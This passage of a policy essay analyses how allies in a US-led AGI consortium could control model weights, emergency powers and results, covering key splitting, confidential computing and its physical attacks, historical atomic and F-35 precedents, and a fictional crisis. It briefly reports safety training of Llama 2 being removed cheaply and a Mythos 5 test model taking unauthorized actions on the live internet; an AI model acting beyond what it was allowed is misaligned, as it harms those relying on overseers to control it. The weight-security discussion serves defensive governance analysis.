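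An expiry date does little to limit an emergency measure if the person who imposed it can also renew it. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Renewal should therefore require the consent of someone who did not declare the emergency.

**Larger majorities for renewal.** In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes that a legislature should need a larger majority each time it extends an emergency, starting with a simple majority and rising to 60%, 70% and then 80%. If every share in MacAskill's plan carried a vote, the United States could win the first vote alone with its 52%. It would need 8 more points to reach 60%, or 18 to reach 70%. The other founders have only 15 between them, so reaching 70% would require support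 from outside the founding group.

At the beginning, though, the United States could have more than 67% of the votes and pass the first two stages alone. It would be safer to count founders instead of votes. Permission to use a model might need the support of six of the nine founders at every renewal, while a stop might need three at first and more later. The low initial threshold for a stop would keep the leading state from restarting a suspect model simply by refusing to renew the stop. Raising the threshold later would keep a few nervous governments from closing the project indefinitely.

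Such a vote takes place after the emergency measure has begun, so it would not delay the first response, but it could distract the people dealing with the accident. The board should be able to renew a stop on a short written report, without calling the engineers away from their work.

**Later review.** An independent panel could examine every emergency declaration within a month, with access to the computer logs and the secret evidence. Engineers might hesitate to stop a model if they expected punishment for a false alarm, so the treaty should protect anyone who stops a model in good faith. This protection should not cover officials who use a model. Review cannot reverse a successful seizure of power, but it could expose a state that kept declaring emergencies on weak evidence.

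**Stop-only authority.** The leading state could have the power to halt a model in an emergency but not to use it. This limit is the most likely to delay an urgent response. Hugging Face relied heavily on AI to detect and analyse the attack on its systems, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack with help from a Chinese model whose weights were public. A country facing a similar attack on its hospitals might need the consortium's best model within the hour.

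The members could answer most of this objection by approving a short list of defensive uses in advance, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in a member's systems at that member's request. They should also define a stop as an order that applies equally to every government and nationality. The order against Fable 5 would not qualify, since it applied only to foreigners.

The United States could still break these rules at its own data centres, and the allies might not be able to stop it in the first hours. But if a model did something outside the approved list, the allies would know at once that a rule had been broken. Under a general emergency clause, they would first have to prove there had been no emergency, using evidence that the United States might hold and refuse to release.

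## Control of model weights and results

The other members could notice a forbidden use of the model only if the model ran where they could see it. A leading state with its own copy of the weights could run the model in a building they didn't know about.

### What a copy is worth

Someone can copy a set of model weights and leave the original in place, so the other members of the consortium can keep using it without noticing. Most things that governments have shared are different. If one member of Intelsat had taken over a satellite, for example, the others would have lost it and known at once. Consortium members also cannot confirm later that every copy of the weights is gone, which makes an order to delete them hard to enforce.

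Model weights can be copied quickly. Leading laboratories rarely publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 13 minutes.

The copy is useless without compute, but running it takes much less compute than training does. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 13 chips, and an operator would probably use 16. On the 2025 figures given earlier, the United States had enough chips to run about 67,000 copies at once, and the other six G7 members together had enough for about 4,900.

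The United States would get much more out of the weights, but even a small ally could run the model and keep running it after a dispute, because nobody can take back a copy of the weights. The leading state therefore has a strong reason to offer allies access through a service it can switch off, rather than give them the weights.

### Ownership and the other rights over a model

Owning a model is only one of several rights that a treaty could divide among different holders. MacAskill's plan settles some of them.

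| Right | What the holder can do | Position in MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Collect profits and license the model | The consortium owns the models and other intellectual property |
| Possession | Copy the weights | The founders hold them in encrypted form |
| Permission to run | Use the model | Deployment is a major decision, but internal use is unclear |
| Permission to modify | Retrain the model or remove its safeguards | A major decision limits the principles used in training, but no clause covers later changes |
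| Access to results and methods | Build the next model | The consortium owns them, but no clause lets each member see them |

Even ownership does not always bring much influence. Bostrom suggests that an AGI company could issue shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each, so two investors entitled to the same profit could have very different amounts of control.

Permission to modify a model matters because safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models with one graphics chip and less than $200. A state that had permission only to run a model with its safeguards in place could secretly remove them if it had the weights.

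Methods could soon become more valuable than the weights. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Allies who missed a year of improvements would need almost three times as much compute to match that performance. In the middle case of the earlier table on a split, the United States had 2.6 times the allies' compute, and a year's lead in methods would raise its effective advantage to more than seven times.

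### Splitting the key among nine founders

In Forethought's version of the plan, two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. MacAskill wants this safeguard only "if technically feasible". Splitting control of a stored file is feasible. The consortium would encrypt the weights with a key, a short secret number, and give each founder the whole encrypted file but only a share of the key.

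In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to make such shares. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock with 11 hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 12 becomes 1 and 17 becomes 6.

1. A computer picks a random number, say 5, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 5x.
2. It gives the first country f(1) = 12, which becomes 1. The second gets f(2) = 17, which becomes 6, and the third gets f(3) = 22, which becomes 0.
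3. It erases the key and the random number.
4. When the first two countries want the key, they compare their shares. The line rises by 6 − 1 = 5 at each step, so its value at x = 0 is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 on this clock.

The first country cannot work out the key alone. It knows that the line has the value 1 at x = 1, but for every possible key from 0 to 10 there is a line that fits.

For six of nine founders, the computer would use a curve with five random numbers instead of a line with one:

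f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

Reconstructing the key takes six shares, and five reveal nothing about it. Any four founders could block decryption by refusing to take part, or make the weights unrecoverable by losing their shares.

Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States, so six allies could decrypt the weights without American consent. This would help them continue the project if the consortium broke up. The United States would probably object, and could ask for a key in two parts, both needed to decrypt the weights. Washington would hold one part, and the other would be split so that any five of the eight allies could recover it. But the allies' half of the data centres would then be much less useful in a dispute, because the allies could not decrypt the model to run it there.

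The founders would also have to make sure that nobody kept the original key. Cryptographic methods let several parties generate shares together, so that no single computer ever holds the whole key.

### The gap when the model runs

Encryption protects weights in storage, but an ordinary chip can compute only with unencrypted weights. This applies during training too, since the machines read and update the weights at every step. Whoever runs the machines can therefore copy the weights before the founders encrypt them.

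The six-founder rule would therefore restrict only the first use. If six founders unlocked a model to help with medical research, the host could keep a readable copy and later use it for something else without asking anyone.

Limiting how fast data can leave the facility could stop a hacker or a single disloyal engineer from stealing it. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about 93 days to transfer. But the host state could change the limit or carry the drives out.

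Confidential computing is the most practical way to narrow the gap. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot normally read. Before releasing the key, the founders could ask the processor for an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. They would send their shares of the key to the protected area only if the software matched the version they had approved.

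Confidential computing already works well for running models on a small number of chips. Zhu and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can also encrypt the connections between processors, which is necessary to protect a large model. But no laboratory is publicly known to have protected a whole frontier training run this way, in which tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

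Physical custody of the servers is also a serious weakness. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use these keys to fake Nvidia's protections too. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks. A host state would have a far larger budget and could take its time. The US government could also put pressure on Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American companies.

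Confidential computing would still be useful because it would stop ordinary administrators from copying the weights. A host government would have to mount a deliberate attack to get them, which inspectors might discover.

**Joint computation** would give stronger protection, because no machine would ever hold the readable weights. Suppose a weight is 7, and two countries hold it as 3 and 4. To multiply it by an input of 5, one country calculates 15 and the other 20. These add up to the correct answer, 35, but the countries don't combine their results until the model's final layer, because anyone who knew both the input and the answer could work out the weight.

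Additions of this kind take little computation, but many other steps in a model require the countries' computers to exchange messages. Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that their system took about five minutes to generate one token, a word or part of a word, with a model of seven billion weights. An ordinary server producing 50 tokens a second would be 15,000 times faster. Researchers have since built much faster systems, but the method remains too slow for a frontier model, which would be far larger.

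A cruder approach would be to keep half of the model's layers in Virginia and the other half in Germany. Each token would require a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes roughly 90 milliseconds, so one conversation could receive at most about 11 tokens a second. That would be tolerable for many uses. Either country could stop the model by switching off its half, but each could also keep its layers and train replacements for the missing ones, probably for less than the cost of a new model. Training across the ocean would be much harder than running the model because far more data would have to move between the sites.

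### How jointly owned results could stay in one country

If an engineer at the operating company in Virginia found a method that halved the cost of training, the consortium would own it under the treaty. But an American official could classify the description, so the project's Japanese and Dutch engineers could not read it. Even without classification, the company might need an export licence before explaining the method to them.

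The company could also claim that the method never belonged to the consortium. Research contracts usually distinguish "background" knowledge, which a contractor already had and keeps, from "foreground" knowledge, which it produces with the client's money. Engineers at an AI laboratory refine the same code for years, so it would be hard to determine which improvements the consortium had paid for.

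Patents would not necessarily get around this. Under an American law of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defence agency asks. About 6,000 such orders are in force. People who invent something in the United States also need permission to apply for a foreign patent until six months after they file an American application.

Courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, since a training program sets them rather than a person. The owner might have to rely on trade-secret law, which protects information only as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An operating company could cite this requirement as a legitimate reason to show its work to as few people as possible.

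Export law could cover the weights too. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of many closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The models the consortium most wanted to build would probably exceed that threshold, since MacAskill would require approval only above 10^27. If a later government revived the rule, moving the project's weights from Virginia to Germany could need American permission.

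A duty to deliver the results would protect the allies better than an ownership clause. For example, the agreement could require the company to deposit its code, training records and encrypted weights every week in an archive with copies in two allied countries. Allies would notice a missing deposit within days. The archive would also give foreign spies another target, so the United States could reasonably insist on strong security for it.

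### The wartime atomic partnership

Britain once had a written promise of shared results from an American-led weapons project and a right to veto the weapon's use, but it had largely lost both within five years.

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Britain was then ahead of the United States and shared its findings. In October President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or run it jointly, but the British replied coolly. By the following summer the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset".

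Britain now wanted a joint project, but the United States needed one much less. In January 1943 American officials limited the exchange of information to what the recipient could use during the war. Britain had no prospect of building its own bomb in time, so this rule shut its scientists out of most of the work on weapon design and large plants. Some American officials suspected that the British mainly wanted a postwar advantage for their industry. Churchill complained to Roosevelt for months, while his advisers considered a separate British project and found it would be slow and very expensive.

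Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to other countries without each other's consent. Churchill also agreed to let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the partnership. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange information fully, but access to information about the design and operation of large plants depended on separate arrangements. About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, but the British had almost no access to the plutonium plant at Hanford.

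The consent clause was used once, on 4 July 1945, when the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Churchill had approved this without much discussion, and Britain made no serious attempt to influence the decision.

Roosevelt and Churchill had signed another note in September 1944, promising full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find his copy. President Truman signed a brief statement in November 1945 supporting "full and effective cooperation", but the following April he denied that the statement obliged the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant.

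Congress then made most cooperation illegal. The Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, became law on 1 August 1946. It classified nearly all information about atomic weapons and the production of their materials as "restricted data", and made no exception for Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement because the two leaders had kept it secret. They had also become more cautious after Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, was arrested that March.

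When leading senators learned of the consent clause in 1947, they were appalled that Britain could veto the use of American weapons. Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted it removed before Congress voted on the Marshall Plan, which Britain badly needed. On 7 January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent in an arrangement called the modus vivendi. The United States also received all of the Belgian Congo's uranium output for two years. Britain got an exchange of information on nine subjects, but the exchange was much narrower than it had hoped.

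The British veto was weak because Britain did not guard the bombs or hold a key to them. By 1947 it also needed American money more than the United States needed British consent. Britain shared control of the uranium supply, but it traded much of that leverage for access to information, and the United States could still limit that access.

Secrecy made the promise easier to break, so a public treaty approved by Congress would better protect allies in an AGI consortium. Congress could still override it, because American courts generally follow a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

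Britain did keep what its scientists had learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of the British bomb, which his team tested in October 1952. This is a good argument for putting allied engineers inside an AGI project, since they keep their knowledge when a partnership ends. But another member of the British mission, Klaus Fuchs, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. American fears about sharing secrets with Britain were therefore well founded, although the McMahon Act came too late to stop him.

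Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. If the leading state in an AGI consortium shut out an ally for ten years, the ally might have little to offer by then.

### Source code and the F-35

The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for an allied AI project, gives its partners unequal access. Belfield describes three tiers, which reflect how much money each country contributed. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts it can bid for and how soon it gets aircraft.

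Britain was the only partner in the top tier and promised about $2 billion for development. It wanted the aircraft's source code so that it could repair and upgrade its jets without American help. In 2006 a British minister told Congress that Britain might not buy the aircraft without enough technology to operate it independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then announced an agreement in principle. But in 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner, including Britain, would receive the source code.

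The United States instead set up facilities where partners could update data the aircraft needs, such as descriptions of enemy radars. British and Australian staff do this work at a laboratory on an American air base in Florida. They can adapt the aircraft to their own needs within limits, but cannot freely rewrite its software.

Turkey lost its access to the F-35 programme altogether. It had joined in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it began receiving S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia. The United States announced Turkey's removal five days later, saying that the Russian system could collect information about the F-35's ability to avoid radar.

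This was a reasonable security concern, and some other partners shared it. Still, Turkey's contributions gave it little protection. The Pentagon expected to spend at least $500 million replacing the Turkish suppliers, and it kept buying some of their parts well past its first deadline of March 2020. These difficulties did not change the US decision. The aircraft already built for Turkey stayed in the United States, which later bought eight of them for its own air force.

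An ally that uses an AGI model through an American data centre would be in a weaker position than a country with F-35s on its own airfields. The aircraft can fly for a while without new parts, but remote access to a model can end in seconds.

### Allied access to restricted models in 2026

Companies already give allied governments different levels of access to their strongest models. Anthropic gives Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, only to vetted organizations through its Project Glasswing programme. About 50 organizations, most of them American, received Mythos Preview when it appeared in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*.

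Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had access to the preview. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The countries listed by Hindustan Times include all of MacAskill's eight junior founders except Britain. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also on the list. On the same day, the White House published its voluntary system for early access to new models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the American government would see certain models before any other "trusted partner", and that the threshold for choosing those models is classified. Allies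 could not tell whether the government was applying the threshold fairly.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then interrupted the expansion. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. The order did not name Mythos Preview, and National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to that model. When the government partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, more than 100 American institutions regained it, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

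The table covers access outside the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The British institute tests it |
| 2 June | Mythos | Anthropic announces access for organizations in more than 15 countries, NATO and ENISA |
| Before 9 June | Fable 5 | The British institute helps test its safeguards |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
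| 1 July | Fable 5 | Public access returns, while Anthropic plans wider access to Mythos 5 |
| August | Mythos 5 | The British institute reports on its tests |
| Before 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The British institute tests it |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | None reported |
| September | Mythos 5 | ENISA begins testing |

Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a Turkish newspaper report, relates Anthropic's explanation that the British institute deliberately tested a version of Mythos 5 without the usual safety restrictions and gave it internet access. The model then took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The British government therefore learned something about the model that it could not easily have learned as an ordinary customer.

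The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities, before its release. A Bulgarian newspaper report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, reports that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing working exploits, and that OpenAI plans looser limits for vetted defenders.

In September that access became less certain. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the British institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch, although comparable American organizations had received it. According to Dünya, every organization with access to the model was American. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

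TNW reports that British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist and thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. If the government privately asked Anthropic to withhold the model, that was informal control, but Anthropic has not explained its decision and may have acted on its own. Withholding one model might not have been a policy, since the British institute had just tested Astra, but the later reports make a policy more likely. Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If so, useful expertise did not guarantee access for an ally, as Britain also found in 1943.

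A legal right to inspect models may not guarantee prompt access either. RUSI explains that the EU's AI Office can require access to general-purpose models by law, but laboratories are reluctant to grant it because the office also regulates them. ENISA, which has a different role, waited months for Mythos 5 and still lacked the newer version when it began testing.

The American government can use a model for more than testing. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. None of the accounts of allied access describes similar help or a transfer of weights. An ally can therefore understand a model's dangers well and still depend on the United States to use it.

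A paper from the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is sensible, since a contract with Anthropic could not have stopped the Commerce Department's order in June. But a guarantee of access to "the model" would let the United States give its allies Fable while keeping Mythos, so the agreement should specify the model version, its safeguards and the date by which every founder must receive it.

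## How the channels combine in a crisis, and what allies could do

Each safeguard discussed so far, including a guarantee of access, protects only one channel. In a crisis the leading state could use several channels together, and what happened in one might cause the safeguard on another to fail.

### An invented case

The following case is fiction, and it gives the allies better terms than MacAskill's plan does. The consortium has his nine founders and his voting rules, so a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders. An American laboratory runs the project from Virginia, and American agencies handle security. The treaty also contains these safeguards:

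- Each founder has an engineer in the group that tests models, with a right to the full results.
- The laboratory has 72 hours to tell every founder about a dangerous ability.
- Nobody may decrypt or copy the weights without the consent of six founders.
- Any three founders can switch off the project's data centres.
- The host can declare a security emergency, but it lapses after 14 days unless six founders renew it.

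At 10 p.m. on a Monday, a new model breaks into a detailed simulation of a rival state's air-defence network. The simulation contains military secrets, so the laboratory has given the test to a separate team of Americans. The team's leader phones the Pentagon before midnight. The call breaks no rule, because the laboratory still has almost three days to tell the other founders. In a real case, too, a company would often know first. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

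On Tuesday, American officials mark the results NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals). This violates the allied engineers' right to full results, unless the separate team falls outside "the group that tests models". The engineers cannot complain, because they don't know about the test.

On Wednesday, American intelligence reports that the rival is trying to steal the weights, which may well be true. The United States declares an emergency and suspends foreign staff, as the treaty allows. That night, technicians copy the weights from the running machines to a military data centre. Copying them is the clearest breach so far, though government lawyers call the copy a backup.

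At 9 p.m. on Thursday, an hour before the deadline, the founders receive a two-page summary and an American request to deploy the model at once. Britain and Australia agree. The other six founders want three months of tests, so the request fails. The United States accepts the result but uses the military copy anyway, calling the work internal research. Whether this breaks another rule depends on what the treaty means by "deploy".

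On Friday three suspicious founders use the switch, and the project's machines stop within minutes. Those were the only machines whose records the allies had a right to inspect, and the military copy is still running.

Six founders refuse to renew the emergency, so it lapses two weeks after the United States declared it. By then the military has had the model for 14 days. If the military has 100,000 chips and each copy of the model needs 16, it can run 6,250 copies at once. Over two weeks, they do as much work as one copy could in about 240 years.

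The United States could then set conditions for letting the allies back in. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 ended similarly. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only that the model was secure, but a government that decides when a model returns can also ask for other changes while users wait.

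### Where the allies could have stopped it

The split key protected the stored weights, but the model was already running, so a readable copy was in the machines' memory. The vote covered deployment but perhaps not internal use, and the switch covered only the project's own data centres.

To use the model without the allies' consent, the United States needed readable weights, chips, skilled staff, and enough time before the allies found out. The allies could have stopped it by denying it any one of these. They could do little about the chips or the American staff, so their best chance was to protect the weights or find out sooner.

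Protecting the weights requires closing every route to them. Suppose there are three routes: the memory of a running machine, a forged approval to decrypt, and a tampered software update. If each has an independent 80% chance of being secure, the chance that all three are secure is 51%. Protecting the decryption key perfectly against forged approvals would raise it to 64%.

Shortening the time looks more promising. If the test system had automatically alerted all nine capitals on Monday night, three founders could have switched off the machines on Tuesday, before anyone copied the weights. The United States would object to sharing the results of a military test, so the alert could be limited to the fact that a model had passed an agreed danger level. It would still cause some needless halts, and a government that expected a halt might copy the weights before the test.

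Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises shorten the time for decisions, weaken vetoes and make governments more willing to coordinate. They hope this could produce international agreements that are impossible today. But within a consortium, the same pressure would help whoever already had the model, because a founder might drop an objection if it believed a rival was about to attack. Their advice to agree on trigger conditions and draft agreements beforehand would therefore be especially useful to weaker members.

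### What the allies could withhold

The allies would also have leverage outside the treaty. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill lists steps they could threaten, such as refusing to supply chip-making equipment, banning their citizens from American AI projects and closing their markets to American AI products.

The table gives a rough idea of how soon each would hurt the leading state. Only the figure for servicing comes from a published report. The others are estimates based on how long each step in making chips takes and how quickly people could respond.

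| What the allies could withhold | Main holders | Time until it hurts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | Netherlands, Germany | 1–2 years | They contain American parts |
| Servicing of those machines | Netherlands | 12–18 months for older machines | It would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | 1–3 months | South Korea relies on American defence |
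| Wafers and chemicals | Japan | A few months | Buyers can build up stocks |
| Engineers | All eight allies | Days at allied sites, months elsewhere | Many would refuse to leave |
| Markets | All eight allies | 3–6 months | Allied users would lose too |
| Data-centre sites | All eight allies | Minutes to days | Only the machines there would stop |
| Legitimacy | All eight allies | Days | The leader must care about it |

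Lithography machines print circuits on silicon wafers, and ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) type needed for the most advanced chips. The Romanian news report *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* (HotNews.ro) says the machines take months to assemble. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output next year and in 2028. It could therefore sell a withheld machine to another customer, which makes a threat to withhold machines cheaper to carry out.

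ASML also keeps some control over its machines after selling them. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that the company knows the location of all 340 EUV machines it has made and monitors them online. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), output at Chinese factories using ASML's older machines would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months without servicing. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely, which would disrupt production much sooner. But most of the damage would fall on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which also supply the allies.

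Memory might be a faster lever, because an AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, estimates that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 88% of that market. Japanese companies also supply important chipmaking materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major suppliers of silicon wafers, and several other Japanese firms as suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

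Japan has used this kind of leverage against another American ally. In July 2019 it tightened export controls on photoresists and two other chip materials bound for South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, and their owners looked for other suppliers. Japan still allowed some exports, and a full embargo would probably have done more damage.

None of these measures would disable chips that were already in data centres. Suppose American computing capacity doubles every year. If all new supplies stopped on the first day of the invented crisis, the United States would have only 2.6% less capacity after two weeks than it would have had otherwise, and 50% less after a year. The allies' control over chip supplies therefore gives them much more influence over the founding treaty than over an emergency.

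Allies would find it harder to withhold skilled people than machines. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the allies' leverage because it includes immigrants who have built careers in the United States and might ignore an order to return. The allies would probably attract more of them with a project at home than with a ban.

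Closing allied markets would hurt American companies before it hurt the American government, which might accept the loss in exchange for a military advantage. Switching off an allied data centre would have an immediate effect, but only on the allied half of the project. The allies could condemn the United States within hours, but this would help only if American leaders cared about the criticism.

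### The limits of the Dutch lever

The Netherlands would have trouble freely using even ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. ASML's San Diego division develops and builds the light source in every one of them (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). American export controls can therefore apply to the machines, as they do to foreign-made chips. The Netherlands limited exports to China in 2019 and 2023 under American pressure.

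Casteels responds to two researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels institute, who argue that Europe has leverage because the United States needs Dutch help to keep advanced machines out of China. He accepts the reasoning but thinks they confuse the Netherlands with Europe, since each EU country controls its own exports. He also thinks the Netherlands would have more trouble replacing American markets and components than the United States would have replacing Dutch consent.

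The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, will test this argument. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own controls to machines with even one American component. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" on 2 December. HotNews.ro reported that Congress might pass it that month as part of the annual defence bill.

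Whatever happens to the bill, the dispute is about sales to China, and an allied embargo on the United States would be far more hostile. *Challenges to Chokepoints* warns that nobody has empirically tested how much leverage such positions give middle powers. Even if the Netherlands could resist one American demand, it might not be able to impose one of its own.

### Bargaining as a bloc

MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before making an agreement with the United States, and then invite other countries to join. Together they would have more bargaining power and be a better check on American power. He adds that their threats might not need to be very credible, because his plan asks so little of the United States. By the same reasoning, demanding stronger safeguards would require more credible threats.

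Each of the main chip suppliers can already hold up production alone, because an advanced chip needs Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese materials and usually South Korean memory. A coalition would therefore not give them much more technical power, but each country lacks protection from retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state can extract concessions by coordinating threats across many economic relationships. The United States could respond to a Dutch refusal by imposing tariffs or limiting access to its AI models.

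An example with invented numbers shows why acting together might help. Suppose better terms are worth 3 units to each of eight allies, and the United States can do 12 units of harm in total before the cost to its own companies becomes too high. An ally acting alone would lose 12 units and gain 3, so it would give in. If all eight acted together and shared the harm equally, each would lose 1.5 units and gain 3.

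The coalition would still be fragile. Staying in would be worth a net 1.5 to each ally, so the United States could break it up by offering one essential supplier a private deal worth 2. The members would need to promise not to make separate deals, and to compensate any country that suffered more than its share of retaliation.

The allies have not agreed on anything like this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes South Korea using its place in AI supply chains to bargain by aligning with the United States. European trade ministers discussed the MATCH Act on 30 November. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that they agreed a joint European response was important, but the Dutch minister saw no need to say yet what it would be.

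The coalition could start with only the four chip-supplying countries, which include enough founders to block a major decision. They might hesitate to use their leverage for safeguards that also helped Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so those countries would need to offer something in return, such as sites, money or staff.

The timing of the allies' deliveries would matter as much as the amount. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough of ASML's older machines for three years of expansion. If the leading state did the same before signing a treaty, the allies would have little left to withhold. To prevent this, they could release machines and memory every three months, as long as inspectors still had access to the project.

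The allies could also ask for the best new chips to go to the project first. Belfield raises the possibility of selling them only to the joint project at some point. That would limit growth in the American computing capacity outside the project that the United States would rely on after a split. He acknowledges that it would also concentrate frontier development in perhaps one project instead of four, so the allies would have more to lose if they failed to control it.

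Forethought's newsletter essay on the middle powers takes a harder line, arguing that they should be willing to turn to China if the United States denies them the AI access they need for their security, because no other alternative is credible. This might get American officials' attention, but it could also convince them that the allies were a security risk. A joint project of the allies' own would be less dangerous, though it would take years and still depend on American chips at first.

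The essay also suggests that the allies threaten to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks its promises. Such a threat would have an immediate effect if anyone believed it. But the United States has nuclear weapons, and the allies depend on it for their defence.

### The leading state might leave or never join

All of this assumes that the United States would want a consortium, which recent American policy gives good reason to doubt. In January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, including the UN's climate convention.

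These decisions fit Stone's warning that a leading state may disengage if it finds the limits on its influence too burdensome. They are weaker evidence of how the United States would treat an organization it dominated. The United States stayed in the IMF, where it can block the largest decisions. But a veto isn't always enough to keep it in, since it decided to leave the climate convention even though decisions there are made by consensus and it could have blocked them.

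The reasons to join an AGI project would also differ. MacAskill thinks sharing the cost would matter most if American leaders expected AI to be about as important as electricity. If they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they would accept much larger costs, and the allies' more extreme threats would become more believable. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more probable.

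The forecast about informal control applies only if the United States joins, so it would not be disproved if the country stayed out. It would count more directly against the theory if a leading state joined, had plenty of informal influence, and left anyway. This could happen if a new president objected to international organizations on principle.

### Open pressure might replace quiet influence

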